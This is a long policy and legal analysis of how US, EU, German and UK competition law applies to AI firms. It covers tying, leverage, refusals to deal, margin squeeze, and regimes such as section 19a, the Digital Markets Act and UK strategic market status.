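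Meta said it would appeal. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports its complaint that OpenAI and other very large companies could now use for free a service that European businesses pay for. That is a reasonable objection to free access for OpenAI, which has its own popular app, but a weaker one for Luzia or Poke, which have few other ways to reach users. Even they might be able to pay a moderate fee, though. The Commission's full decision, published in October, rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban and that the fee gave rivals meaningful access (MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*).

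No authority has yet decided whether building Meta AI into WhatsApp was illegal. Italy closed its case in June because the Commission's investigation now covered Italian territory (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Meta*). But the Commission has described its investigation as one into Meta's access policy, so it may or may not take up the tying theory that started the Italian case. Restored access helps people who look for another assistant on WhatsApp, but Meta AI is still already there when they open the app.

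### Google's answers and Microsoft's Copilot

It is harder to decide whether Google's AI Overviews, the written answers its search engine now places above many of its links, are part of search or a separate product. Davies thinks they are sometimes only a new way to arrange search results, as when someone asks for a three-day meal plan and still has to follow links for the recipes. If the answer is so complete that people don't open a news site, Google has arguably entered the market for news. Readers pay for news subscriptions, which is evidence of separate demand for news. By this reasoning, the same feature could be part of search for one query and a tied product for another, so a court would struggle to write a workable order.

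Turkey's Competition Board began a preliminary inquiry into Google's AI features on August 27, 2026, and ordered interim measures on October 8. Antitrust Intelligence's *Turkish Regulatory Pressure Mounts Over Google’s AI Features* (2026) reported on November 2 that a formal investigation was under way into AI Overviews and AI Mode, a version of search that works more like a chatbot. The Board is concerned, among other things, that these features create obstacles for rival chatbots, which resembles a tying theory. The interim measures, however, concern publishers. Google must offer them fair terms and let them keep their content out of its AI features without losing their place in ordinary search results.

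Microsoft's Copilot is closer to a conventional tie. Microsoft began selling it to businesses in late 2023 as an add-on to their Office subscriptions for $30 per user a month, and a separate price is good evidence of a separate product. Microsoft later built Copilot into its consumer subscriptions and raised their price.

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued over that change in October 2025. It alleged that Microsoft led about 2.7 million customers to believe they had to accept Copilot and a higher price or cancel, when a cheaper plan without Copilot was available to those who started to cancel. The claim is that Microsoft misled customers, and it does not depend on market power. In a tying case, Microsoft could point to the cheaper plan as proof that nobody had to take Copilot, and a plaintiff could reply that customers could not choose a plan they didn't know about.

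In the United States, the FTC opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft in late 2024. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that the agency had questioned Microsoft's competitors about its bundling of AI and security software with Windows and Office. Questioning competitors is an early step and doesn't commit the FTC to a tying claim.

The nearest European precedent involves Teams, Microsoft's program for chat and video meetings. Slack, a rival, complained in 2020 that Microsoft had tied Teams to Office. In September 2025 the Commission accepted Microsoft's promise to sell Office without Teams at a lower price and make it easier for competing programs to work with Office. The price difference corrects the main weakness of the earlier Windows remedy. But Slack waited five years for this outcome, much longer than most AI products have existed.

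### When the tying product is itself an AI system

Meta, Google and Microsoft each had a strong position in an older product before they added AI to it. An authority could define a market for messaging, search or office software, show dominance there, and treat the AI assistant as the added product. But when an AI firm puts many abilities into one system, AI is both the source of its power and the thing it adds. No authority seems to have tested such a case. X Corp. and xAI's suit against OpenAI comes close, but it concerns how ChatGPT reached iPhone users rather than how many things ChatGPT can do.

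If the company in the opening example sued the AI firm over the note-taking feature, it would first have to prove market power in assistants, which means persuading a court to accept a market for them. It could probably show separate demand for note-taking apps, and it could show that no one can buy the assistant without the feature. It would then have to prove that the feature shut rivals out. Its best evidence would be that customers stopped paying $10 for note-taking because they now get it free.

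The AI firm would answer that customers remain free to use the app and that it merely improved its assistant. In a US court that applied the rule of reason, this defense would usually succeed unless the plaintiff had evidence of other exclusionary conduct, such as the firm blocking the app from users' calendars on the day it launched its own feature, or forbidding business customers to install competing apps. Microsoft lost because of conduct like this and design changes it could not explain, not because it had developed a browser.

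A European authority would have less to prove at first, because it would need to show only that the tie was capable of excluding rivals. Deciding what to order would be harder. The Commission was able to order Microsoft to sell Windows without a media player because engineers can remove one. They can't remove note-taking from a language model as cleanly, since the model uses the same skills to summarize a book or answer an email. The authority could make the firm sell its recording and filing tools separately, or let other apps connect to the assistant on equal terms. But the model could still turn a transcript into notes, which may be all many users want.

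## When an AI firm's entry into other markets becomes unlawful leverage

An AI firm can use its position in one market to gain ground in another without tying or bundling anything. If it rents its model to companies that make legal, coding and bookkeeping software, it can launch competing applications and then charge those companies more for the model, give them new versions late, or cut them off. US courts once thought a monopolist broke the law by gaining any advantage in a second market this way. They now require much more to find a violation, though European courts require less than US courts do.

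### From an advantage to a near-monopoly

The broad US rule comes from *Berkey Photo, Inc. v. Eastman Kodak Company* (1979), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. Kodak had monopoly power in film and cameras, and it also sold photofinishing, the developing and printing of customers' pictures. Berkey, which competed with Kodak in cameras and photofinishing, complained that Kodak had used its power over film and cameras to gain an advantage in photofinishing. Kodak never came close to controlling the photofinishing market, but the court held that a monopolist can break the law by using its power this way. It reasoned that the law tolerates a fairly won monopoly only to preserve the incentive to compete, and that this doesn't justify letting the winner use its power in other markets.

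The court relied partly on a 1948 Supreme Court case about a cinema chain. The chain owned the only theaters in some towns and used its buying power there to get exclusive rights to films in towns where it had rivals.

*Berkey Photo* also limited when a firm's breadth could make it liable. A company with several businesses may produce more cheaply, develop better complementary products and save on transaction costs, but the court said that such gains "cannot by themselves be considered uses of monopoly power". Even under this 1979 standard, an AI firm would not have been liable merely because its bookkeeping tool benefited from the same model as its coding tool. It might have been liable for raising the model's price to rival bookkeeping companies, because only a firm with power over models could sustain such an increase.

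The decision also covers head starts. Kodak launched its pocket-sized 110 camera and a new film in March 1972, and no rival shipped a 110 camera until around Christmas. Berkey argued that a company with Kodak's power should have given competitors enough notice to launch on the same day. The court disagreed and threw out an award of $15.25 million for lost camera sales. Under *Berkey Photo*, an AI firm would not break the law merely by letting its own application team work with a new model before outside developers see it.

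The Supreme Court began to narrow the law in a case that had little to do with leverage. Shirley and Larry McQuillan distributed products made from a shock-absorbing polymer and were designing a horseshoe pad that used it. The manufacturer took away their territory, started selling a pad that was allegedly indistinguishable from theirs, and stopped accepting their orders. A jury awarded them $1.74 million, which was then tripled. The Ninth Circuit upheld the award, reasoning that the jury could infer attempted monopolization from unfair conduct alone.

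In *Spectrum Sports v. McQuillan* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. To prove attempted monopolization, a plaintiff must show anticompetitive conduct, a specific intent to monopolize, and a dangerous probability that the defendant will gain a monopoly in a particular market, not just that the defendant treated a smaller company badly.

Eleven years later, the U.S. Supreme Court applied this requirement to leverage in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP*. A law firm that bought its local phone service from AT&T claimed that Verizon, which owned the local network in New York, had filled rivals' orders late or not at all to discourage customers from leaving. The Second Circuit thought this might be unlawful leverage. The Supreme Court said in a footnote that a leverage claim requires both a dangerous probability of monopolizing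 the second market and conduct that is itself anticompetitive.

Mondaq's *US Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Trinko Decision* calls the footnote perhaps the most significant part of the ruling. *Deconstructing Trinko* (2024) accuses the Court of disparaging well-accepted doctrines, including leverage. The footnote deals only briefly with a rule that had stood for 25 years, and the Court noted that the law firm had barely discussed the theory. But many scholars had already lost confidence in the rule. Barnett says that antitrust scholarship now accepts leverage theory only in particular circumstances.

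The change matters a great deal to a firm that gains a little in many markets. Suppose an AI firm with a monopoly in renting out models gives developers a worse service than its own applications get, and its share rises from 20% to 25% in each of 40 application markets. If annual sales in each market are $200 million, the firm gains $10 million a year in each, or $400 million in total. Rivals in all 40 markets could have brought leverage claims under *Berkey Photo*, but probably none could under *Trinko*, because a 25% share is far below a monopoly and a judge can't add the 40 small gains together to find a danger of one. This is probably the clearest example of how market-by-market analysis can leave out the combined effect of gains across many markets.

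The rivals could still allege tying if the AI firm required customers to take its bookkeeping tool along with its model. A tying claim doesn't require a near-monopoly in the second market. The rivals could also argue that the firm was protecting its monopoly in models, as Microsoft protected Windows by weakening Netscape. For example, a coding tool that lets programmers choose among several companies' models makes it easier to leave the leading one. If the AI firm weakened that tool to keep customers from switching, the market at issue would be the market for models, which the firm already monopolized.

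### Europe's wider rule

The main European precedent is *Tetra Pak II* (1996). Tetra Pak had at least 90% of the market for aseptic packaging, which keeps milk fresh without refrigeration. It was also the leading seller of ordinary milk cartons, but the European Commission had not shown that it was dominant in that market. The Commission fined it for tying and below-cost pricing in ordinary cartons, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision.

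The European Court of Justice's *TeliaSonera Sverige* (2011), a later case about broadband, restates the rule. Article 102 normally doesn't apply when a dominant firm's conduct and its effects are both outside the market it dominates. Special circumstances can justify an exception when the two markets are closely associated. In *Tetra Pak II*, the markets had largely the same customers, and about 35% of Tetra Pak's customers bought both kinds of packaging. The court compared Tetra Pak's position to dominance over both markets together.

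That comparison is one of the few times a court has treated a firm's presence in several markets as part of its power. An AI firm that dominated the market for business assistants and also sold bookkeeping software to the same businesses might be in a similar position. The argument would be weaker if the firm sold video games instead of bookkeeping software.

In *Google Shopping* (2024), the same court considered Google's practice of putting its own price-comparison service at the top of its search results, with pictures, while its algorithms pushed competing services far down the list. The Commission had fined Google €2.42 billion for this in 2017. Google argued that rivals were in effect demanding access to its search page, so the Commission should have had to prove that they couldn't operate without it. The court rejected this argument because Google already gave rivals access, only on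 worse terms than it gave itself.

*Google Shopping* therefore establishes that unequal treatment can be an abuse even if the firm hasn't refused to deal with anyone. But the court did not forbid every dominant firm to favor its own products. It relied on the facts that users mostly clicked on the first few results, that Google supplied a large share of the comparison sites' visitors, and that the sites could not effectively replace those visitors from other sources. An authority that accused an AI firm of giving its own applications faster answers would need similar evidence about how much the slower answers hurt other developers.

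In *Android Auto* (2025), Google had refused to make an app from the energy company Enel work on Android Auto, its system for using phone apps on a car's screen. The app helped drivers find and reserve charging points for electric cars. The Italian Competition Authority fined Google about €102 million for the refusal. The European Court of Justice held that such a refusal can be an abuse even if the app can survive without the platform, as long as the dominant company developed the platform for others to use and access would make the app more attractive.

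Google could justify a refusal if access would endanger the platform's security or be technically impossible. If it had not yet built the necessary software, it might have to do so within a reasonable time, though it could ask for an appropriate payment. The WhatsApp dispute also raised the question of when a company may refuse access to its platform, in this case one that Meta had opened to outside businesses.

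This precedent probably fits AI models well, because AI firms build their developer services for outsiders to use. A dominant AI firm would struggle to argue that it had created such a service only for itself.

In the example of 40 small gains, a European authority could challenge the AI firm's conduct in each closely linked market without showing that the firm was close to a monopoly in any of them. But it would still have to prove that the firm was dominant in AI models. None of the three precedents would cover a firm that had 25% of each of 50 markets and was dominant in none.

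### AI firms that compete with their customers

Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) argues that application developers already face these questions in practice. As models become more alike, AI firms find it harder to earn high margins from them, so they move into applications to pay for their data centers. They then compete with the companies that rent their models.

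Coding is the main example. Cursor, a popular coding tool, relied largely on Anthropic's models when Anthropic launched its own tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. A year later, Cursor, Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had roughly equal market shares and together held over 70% of the market. When Anthropic released tools for legal and financial work in February 2026, the stock prices of the information companies Thomson Reuters and RELX fell sharply. Brookings thinks investors probably overreacted, because most law firms and financial companies will still want an outside supplier to check software they rely on for important work.

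Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its services to "build a competing product or service" without its approval. Brookings reads this as covering applications as well as rival models, so Anthropic could in principle enforce it against any customer whose coding or legal tool competed with its own. Brookings says all the major AI firms have policies that let them disconnect competing applications, but the terms it quotes from Google and OpenAI only forbid customers to develop competing models.

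It describes three cases in which Anthropic restricted access:

- In April 2025, it cut off Windsurf, a startup with a coding tool built on Anthropic's models, when OpenAI was about to buy the company. Anthropic's chief science officer said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".
- In August 2025, it cut off OpenAI, saying that OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before its launch.
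- In January 2026, it blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through Cursor to help develop its own model.

OpenAI and xAI make models themselves, so their cases are weak evidence of how AI firms treat companies that make only applications. Windsurf's case is better evidence because Anthropic was starting to sell Claude Code to the same customers. But OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf gave Anthropic another reason to stop supplying it.

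A cutoff hurts a developer only if no other model can replace the one it lost. Brookings notes that OpenAI and Google offered models about as good at coding as Anthropic's, and that Chinese companies offered much cheaper open models. One venture capitalist it quotes estimated an 80% chance that a startup seeking money from his firm was using a Chinese open model. Large companies used these models much less.

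But at the end of 2025, three firms had almost 90% of the $37 billion that businesses spent on models: Anthropic with 40%, OpenAI with 27% and Google with 21%. If all three refused to supply a certain kind of application, its developer would have few alternatives. Existing law would not deal with this easily. None of these shares alone would normally establish monopoly power in the US or dominance in the EU. If the firms adopted similar policies independently, section 1 of the Sherman Act would not apply, because it covers only agreements. US courts have generally refused to treat several independent companies as sharing one monopoly. EU law recognizes collective dominance, but authorities rarely prove it.

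### When cutting off a developer is illegal

According to Brookings, current US law gives developers little hope, mainly because *Trinko* narrowed an exception to the rule that firms can choose whom they deal with. The Supreme Court had applied that exception in *Aspen Skiing*, where a company that operated three ski mountains in Aspen ended a joint pass with its only rival there, Highlands.

The U.S. Supreme Court gave weight to the history of that pass. Three competing companies had introduced it in 1962, and resorts in other competitive ski areas sold similar passes, so the Court inferred that skiers wanted it. In 1978 the dominant company offered Highlands a fixed share of the revenue, well below what Highlands had usually earned, and one of the dominant company's directors later admitted that he had advocated an offer Highlands could not accept. Highlands' share of Aspen skiing fell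 from 20.5% in its last season on the old terms to 11% four years later.

In *Trinko*, the U.S. Supreme Court called the *Aspen* decision "at or near the outer boundary" of liability and explained why Verizon's conduct was different. A developer that lost access to a model it had been renting would be closer to Highlands, the plaintiff in *Aspen*, than to Verizon's rivals on most of the points the Court used to distinguish the two cases.

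| | Aspen | *Trinko* | A developer cut off from a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier dealings | Voluntary, for many years | Required by the Telecommunications Act of 1996 | Voluntary |
| Price the rival offered | Full retail price | Regulated price based on cost | Usually the published price |
| Sales to others | Lift tickets on sale to the public | Network parts available only to rivals | Model on sale to other businesses |
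| Regulator overseeing access | None | Federal and state | None |

The developer would probably still lose. It would have to prove that the AI firm has monopoly power over models and satisfy the strict test of motive from the Facebook case. An AI firm can usually suggest a legitimate reason for a refusal, such as a shortage of computing power or the risk that a customer will use the model's answers to train a rival. According to *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (2022), since *Trinko* most federal appeals courts have adopted requirements that make refusal-to-deal claims "nearly impossible" to win.

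The test that Slawson describes also requires earlier voluntary dealings, so an AI firm that excludes competing applications from the start is safer than one that allows them at first and bans them later. This gives a cautious firm a reason to put broad restrictions in its terms before it has any plan to enforce them.

The Court's reasons for caution in *Trinko* apply unevenly to AI. It thought that forced sharing could weaken a company's incentive to invest in something worth sharing, which is a serious concern for AI models because they cost a great deal to train. It also worried that judges would have to set prices and other terms. An AI firm usually publishes its prices, so a judge could order it to charge a rival what it charges everyone else. But someone would still have to check that the rival got the same speed, usage limits and early access to new versions. The Court also thought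 antitrust law would add little because telephone regulators had already fined Verizon and were monitoring its performance, but no such regulator oversees access to AI models.

In Europe, the traditional test for refusals comes from *Bronner* (1998), in which a small newspaper publisher wanted to use a larger one's home-delivery service. Wolters Kluwer's *How Indispensable Is Indispensability?* explains that the refused product must be indispensable, so that the refusal would eliminate all viable competition. A developer that could switch to an equally good model would fail this test. *Android Auto* gives the developer an easier test to meet, but the authority would still have to show that the cutoff could harm competition. This would be difficult if the developer could switch within a week and keep its customers.

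### Squeezing a developer's margin

An AI firm can sell its model to other developers and still set prices that keep them from making money from it. For example, a developer might pay an AI firm $8 a month per customer for its model. The AI firm sells its own, equally good application for $10 a month, so the developer can't charge more than that. This leaves a margin of $2, but support, marketing and other software cost the developer another $3 per customer, so it loses $1 a month on each one. Lawyers call this a margin squeeze, or price squeeze.

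If the model costs the AI firm $4 per customer to run and its application has the same $3 of other costs, it earns $3 on each customer of its own and $4 on each customer the developer serves. Every customer who moves from the developer to the AI firm therefore costs it $1. The pattern does not depend on these particular numbers. If w is the price of the model, p the price of the application, c the cost of running the model, and d the other costs, then:

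w + d > p means that w − c > p − c − d

The left side describes the squeeze on an equally efficient developer. The right side means that the AI firm earns more by supplying the developer than by serving the customer itself.

The firm might accept the lower profit because it expects to raise prices once the developers have gone. It might also want to learn about the users directly. Or it might be reaching people who would never have bought a developer's application, in which case it gains $3 without giving anything up.

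US law would probably not stop an AI firm from charging rivals a high price for access to its model while selling its own competing product at a low price. In the Supreme Court's *Pacific Bell Telephone Co. v. linkLine Communications, Inc.* (2009), four internet providers leased capacity on AT&T's telephone lines in California and competed with AT&T to sell broadband. They claimed that AT&T charged them too much for the lines and its own customers too little. The Court considered the two prices separately. AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell to the providers, so it had no duty to sell at a price they liked. Its retail price would be illegal only if it was below cost and AT&T had a dangerous probability of recovering its losses later.

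Truth on the Market's *Linkline Decision is Unanimous* (2009) quotes the Court's conclusion that "Two wrong claims do not make one that is right." WilmerHale's *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* concludes that the decision ended the price squeeze as a separate basis for liability. In the example, the AI firm's cost is $7 and its price is $10, so a claim based on low prices would fail. The developer would have a case only if the firm charged less than $7 and, probably, could make up the loss later.

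The Court had practical reasons for this. A judge protecting a "fair" margin would have to monitor two prices that could both change at any time, and a company could not reliably know whether its prices were legal. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four of nine justices who agreed only with the result, put more weight on the fact that regulators already supervised AT&T's prices. So a squeeze by an unregulated AI firm would be a somewhat different case, but a lower court would still have to follow the majority.

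A developer might instead present the AI firm's prices, restrictive terms and head starts as parts of one plan. In 2024 a federal appeals court let a rival of the power company Duke Energy argue its monopolization case in roughly this way, and the case has since settled. Law360's *Duke Energy Settlement Raises Key Antitrust Questions* (2026) points out that the Supreme Court has developed careful tests for separating lawful conduct, such as ordinary price cuts, from predatory conduct. *linkLine* suggests that a plaintiff can't avoid those tests just by combining two claims that each fail them.

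The European Court of Justice considered almost the same conduct two years after *linkLine* and reached the opposite result. TeliaSonera owned the telephone lines to nearly every Swedish home. It sold broadband capacity on them to other companies and broadband service to the public. The Swedish competition authority argued that the difference between the two prices did not cover TeliaSonera's own costs of selling to the public. The court held that this could be an abuse even if neither price was illegal by itself.

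The European test normally uses the dominant company's costs, to avoid protecting less efficient rivals. If the AI firm's application business had to pay $8 for the model like everyone else and had $3 in other costs, it would lose $1 on every $10 sale, so there is a squeeze. If its other costs were only $1.50, it would make 50 cents per sale, and there would be no squeeze even though the developer was still losing money.

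An authority would also have to show a likely effect on competition. If the AI firm charged more for the model than for the finished application, the court would consider that effect probable. In the example a margin of $2 remains, so the authority would need further evidence that the squeeze makes it harder for developers to compete. The availability of other models matters because a developer that could rent an equally good one for $6 would have total costs of $9 and could make a profit at $10. The AI firm could also defend its prices by showing that they brought efficiencies that benefited customers and outweighed the harm.

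The authority would not have to prove that the AI firm was obliged to sell its model, that it was dominant in applications, or that it could recover any losses. The firm also could not defend itself by arguing that AI is a new and fast-growing market. The court rejected that argument from TeliaSonera, saying that authorities should act especially quickly in such markets, before the damage is done. It added that companies in new markets often accept losses or low profits at first, so a squeeze can be enough to keep them from getting established.

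AI pricing would make the calculation harder than it was for telephone lines. Developers usually pay for a model by the token, while AI firms sell many of their own apps for a flat monthly fee. An average model cost of $8 per customer per month could mean that 70% of customers use $2 worth and 30% use $22 worth. With another $3 in costs per customer, a developer charging $10 would earn $5 a month on each light user and lose $15 on each heavy one. The developer might survive by limiting each customer's use. An authority would have to decide whether the developer should be able to compete for every kind of customer or only for enough of them to stay in business.

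European law also makes it harder to prove that a refusal to supply is unlawful (*Bronner*) than that a margin squeeze is (*TeliaSonera*), so a dominant company could be safer selling nothing to its rivals than selling to them on bad terms. *Android Auto* reduces this problem for platforms that a company built for others to use. US law avoids it by leaving the company mostly free to refuse to sell or to sell on bad terms.

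### Lower prices and the incentive to invent

A good economic objection to restricting AI firms in these ways is that their entry often makes products cheaper. When one company sells the model and another sells the application, each adds its own markup. If the developer in the example used to charge $14 a month, the AI firm's entry at $10 saves every customer $4. A finding that the firm had squeezed the developer could undo some of that saving, because the firm could comply either by cutting the price of its model to $7 or by raising the price of its application to $11. The *linkLine* majority recognized this risk when it warned that companies might raise retail prices to avoid being sued.

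Brookings accepts that AI firms have skills and resources that can benefit customers, especially in coding, and it does not want to keep them out of applications. It prefers the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's recommended rule against unreasonable discrimination between similar customers. The US would need a new law to adopt this rule.

The reply to the objection is that low prices today may mean fewer new applications later. For example, a new kind of application might cost $2 million to develop and have a 20% chance of earning $15 million in profit before development costs. The expected profit of $3 million exceeds the development cost, so the project is worth trying. But if the developer thinks the AI firm has a 50% chance of copying a successful product and reducing its profit to $3 million, the expected profit falls to $1.8 million. That is less than the development cost, so the developer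 won't start the project, and customers won't know that they lost a possible new product.

Research on phone apps gives some support to both sides. Wen Wen and Feng Zhu found that when Android developers faced the threat of a competing app from Google, they put less work into the apps at risk, raised those apps' prices, and moved their effort to other apps. By contrast, Jens Foerderer and colleagues found that after Google launched its Photos app in 2015, other photo apps released more major updates, probably because Google had drawn more attention to such apps. These studies measure the effects of entry alone, and Google did not cut off its rivals in either case. A developer has more to fear from an AI firm that can also raise the developer's costs or end its access.

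The model's owner also needs an incentive to invest, and a rule that forced it to sell too cheaply could reduce spending on better models. In the example, though, ending the squeeze would not require such a low price. If the AI firm charged $7 for its model and $10 for its application, customers would keep the lower price, and the firm would earn $3 a month whichever application they chose. A developer with a better product or lower costs could then afford to stay in business.

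## Laws that look at a firm's position across markets

Rules on leverage apply only to a firm that already has, or nearly has, power in some market. Germany, the European Union and the United Kingdom have passed newer laws for large technology companies that loosen this requirement to different degrees. Germany's law comes closest to treating a firm's breadth across markets as a reason to intervene.

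### Germany's section 19a

Section 19a of the German Competition Act took effect in January 2021. It lets the Bundeskartellamt, the national competition authority, impose special duties on companies of "paramount significance for competition across markets". The authority must first designate the company, and it can then prohibit particular practices. According to the Bundeskartellamt's *Rules for the digital economy*, it considers these factors in particular:

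- the company's market position
- its money and other resources
- whether it is active in several markets, and how they are related
- its access to data that matters for competition
- how far other businesses depend on it to reach their markets

A company's presence in several connected markets therefore counts toward designation by law. Dominance counts too, but the authority doesn't have to find it.

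The law also limits designation to companies "active to a significant extent" in multi-sided markets and networks, according to the translation in Deceptive Design's *German Competition Act Section 19a*. In a multi-sided market, a company connects different groups, as Apple connects iPhone owners with app developers. An AI firm that only sells answers to subscribers has a single group of customers. If its assistant also books hotels or runs other companies' apps, the firm connects users with those businesses and probably meets the condition.

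Germany's competition authority designated Alphabet, Google's parent company, in December 2021, followed by Meta and Amazon in 2022, Apple in 2023 and Microsoft in 2024. Amazon and Apple appealed, and the Federal Court of Justice ruled against both. *Digital platform regulation* (Stange, 2025) explains that, in the Amazon case, the court held that the authority need not identify a specific danger to competition. The company's position only has to give it the kind of strategic options the law is concerned with. In the Apple case, the court added that a company can qualify by running a platform even if it doesn't compete with the businesses that use it. So the authority could designate an AI firm that runs an app store inside its assistant before the firm had harmed anyone or launched its own apps.

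In practice, the authority has relied heavily on dominance. Franck and Peitz (2021), in *Section 19a of the Reformed German Competition Act*, asked whether the law gave the authority too much power. In a later article, they found that the Alphabet, Meta and Amazon decisions each focused on one national market that the company dominated. Google, for example, has over 80% of search in Germany. A firm with 25% of each of fifty markets would be a very different case, because it might not dominate any of them.

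After designating a company, the authority can stop it from favoring its own products, using its data to keep rivals out, or making it hard for customers to move their data. The authority can also act against tying and bundling in a market the company does not yet dominate but could quickly expand in. The company can avoid a prohibition by proving that its conduct is objectively justified.

Section 19a would change the dispute over an AI assistant that adds free note-taking. In an American court, the maker of a note-taking app would have to show that the assistant's owner had market power and that the new feature harmed competition. Under section 19a, if the owner were already designated, the authority could intervene while the owner's share of note-taking was still small, and the owner would have to justify the bundle. The owner could still win by showing that summarizing meetings relies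 on the same general ability as the model's other summarizing.

The authority has already used section 19a against bundling. Google offered carmakers its maps, app store and voice assistant only as a package until it agreed in April 2025 to license them separately. According to the German federal government's report to parliament, *Bericht gemäß § 19a Absatz 4 des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (2026), the authority acted just before this market tipped toward one supplier. That is hard to check because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

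The evidence on speed is better. The Bundesregierung reports that the five designations took less than 15 months on average, and that completed conduct cases took two years and two months. The authority's earlier case about Facebook's use of personal data, brought under ordinary competition law, took eight years and seven months, including appeals. But this comparison slightly overstates how much faster section 19a is, because Google settled all three of the conduct cases that the authority had fully closed. By April 2026, no court had reviewed a conduct decision under the new law.

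A designation lasts five years, and the duties can cover any of the company's services, including new ones. The authority can therefore already impose them on Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, but not on OpenAI's or Anthropic's services, because it has designated neither company.

### The EU's Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) has applied since May 2023. It imposes duties on "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. The European Commission doesn't have to define a market or prove dominance. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if the company meets all of these conditions:

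- It has had at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover for three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, and offers the same service in at least three member states.
- That service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU.
- The service has had that many users in each of the last three years.

The company can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also investigate a company that falls short of the thresholds and designate it on qualitative grounds. Among other factors, it may consider a "conglomerate corporate structure" that lets a company combine data or use its position in one business to help another, so breadth can count as evidence in the EU too.

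However broad a firm's position, its service must be one of ten listed types: online marketplaces and other intermediaries, search engines, social networks, video-sharing platforms, messaging services, operating systems, browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing and online advertising. The duties mostly apply to each listed service the Commission names. By April 2026 it had named 23 services from seven companies.

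For its listed services, a gatekeeper must not rank its own products above competitors' or stop users from switching. It also needs a user's consent before it combines personal data from a listed service with data from its other services. That could slow the growth of the context its assistant has about a user, because the gatekeeper could not feed someone's social media history to the assistant without consent. Breaking the rules can cost a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

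The DMA has so far done more to help AI firms than to restrain them. In July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to give AI developers and search rivals more access to Android features and search data, according to dpa-AFX's *EU Orders Google To Open Android And Search Data To AI Rivals* (2026). The aim is to let other companies' assistants use the same phone features as Gemini. Rival search services, including chatbots that search the web, can also get anonymized data about what people search for and click on.

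### Does an AI assistant fit the list?

Constantin reports that the Commission had not designated any virtual assistants by September 2026, although they are on the DMA's list. In March, European broadcasters had asked it to include assistants such as Siri, even if they fell short of the user thresholds. In its April review, the Commission called the DMA "well-suited" to the rise of AI and saw no need to amend it. Perkins Coie's *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act* adds that the Commission left open the possibility of AI services falling into existing categories, including virtual assistants.

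ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* argues that adding "AI assistants" to the DMA's list of services could put new AI firms under duties designed for a different kind of business. Lawmakers wrote the DMA with companies like Google and Amazon in mind, which connect businesses with users and also sell their own products. Many of the duties are meant to stop such companies from favoring those products. A new AI firm, however, might become the main route to shops, airlines and news sites without owning any of them.

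ICLE also thinks AI models have weaker network effects than social networks. It therefore wants a separate framework for AI, but warns that regulating too soon could discourage experiments while the industry is still changing. It acknowledges, however, that a new gatekeeper could become entrenched while governments wait.

ICLE is right that the duties do not fit every AI firm. But AI firms increasingly sell applications that compete with businesses relying on their models, so favoring their own products is a realistic concern. Weak network effects don't rule out lock-in through context.

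The DMA's existing categories may cover more than ICLE suggests. The DMA defines a virtual assistant as software that responds to requests or questions and gives access to other services or controls connected devices. An assistant that books flights through an airline's website seems to fit this definition, though one that only drafts contracts probably doesn't.

A chatbot might also count as a search engine. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that on August 31 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a separate law that deals mainly with harmful content and other social risks. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU. The DSA and the DMA both define a search engine roughly as a service that can, in principle, search all websites. The August decision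 does not make OpenAI a gatekeeper, but the Commission would now find it awkward to argue that ChatGPT is not a search engine under the DMA.

ChatGPT easily exceeds the 45-million-user threshold, and OpenAI is worth far more than €75 billion. But OpenAI only launched ChatGPT's search function in late 2024, so the function could not yet have had 45 million users for three full years. The Commission would probably have to use the qualitative route, which also lets it designate a company it expects to become entrenched soon.

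In December 2026, the European Commission made Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure the first cloud gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, although neither met the usual size thresholds (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU competition chief promises more DMA and antitrust investigations*). Both have six months to comply. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said that AI and cloud computing were the top priorities and that more investigations were coming. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, wants the Commission to designate dominant AI assistants immediately and investigate whether foundation models need their own category.

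### The UK's strategic market status

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) give a company "strategic market status" in a digital activity linked to the UK. The Act has no fixed list of services. The company must have more than £25 billion in global turnover or more than £1 billion in UK turnover, and the CMA must find that it has substantial and entrenched market power in the activity and a position of strategic significance.

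A company can have strategic significance if it is large, many businesses depend on it, it can influence how other companies behave, or it could extend its market power to a range of other activities. Breadth can therefore help establish strategic significance, but the company must still have market power. The CMA can group several services into one digital activity if they have similar purposes or customers can use them together for a specific purpose. Such a group resembles a cluster market, and the CMA might be able to treat an assistant's writing, search and planning features as one activity in this way.

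In October 2025 the CMA gave Google this status in general search and search advertising. The decision covered AI Overviews and AI Mode but left out the Gemini assistant, though the CMA said it would keep that exclusion under review. In September 2026 the CMA proposed adding AI assistants to the screens on which Android and Chrome users choose a search engine. Telecompaper's *UK wants Google to add AI assistants to Android, Chrome search choice* quotes the CMA as citing "rapid developments" in how people look for information, including greater use of ChatGPT and Perplexity.

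Under the UK plan described in EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026), people setting up a new Android phone or installing Chrome would have to make a selection on a choice screen before continuing. They would see the screen again each year but could skip it then. To appear on the screen, an AI assistant would need to meet standards for general search, technical quality and security. Google would assess applications every six months and report its decisions to the CMA.

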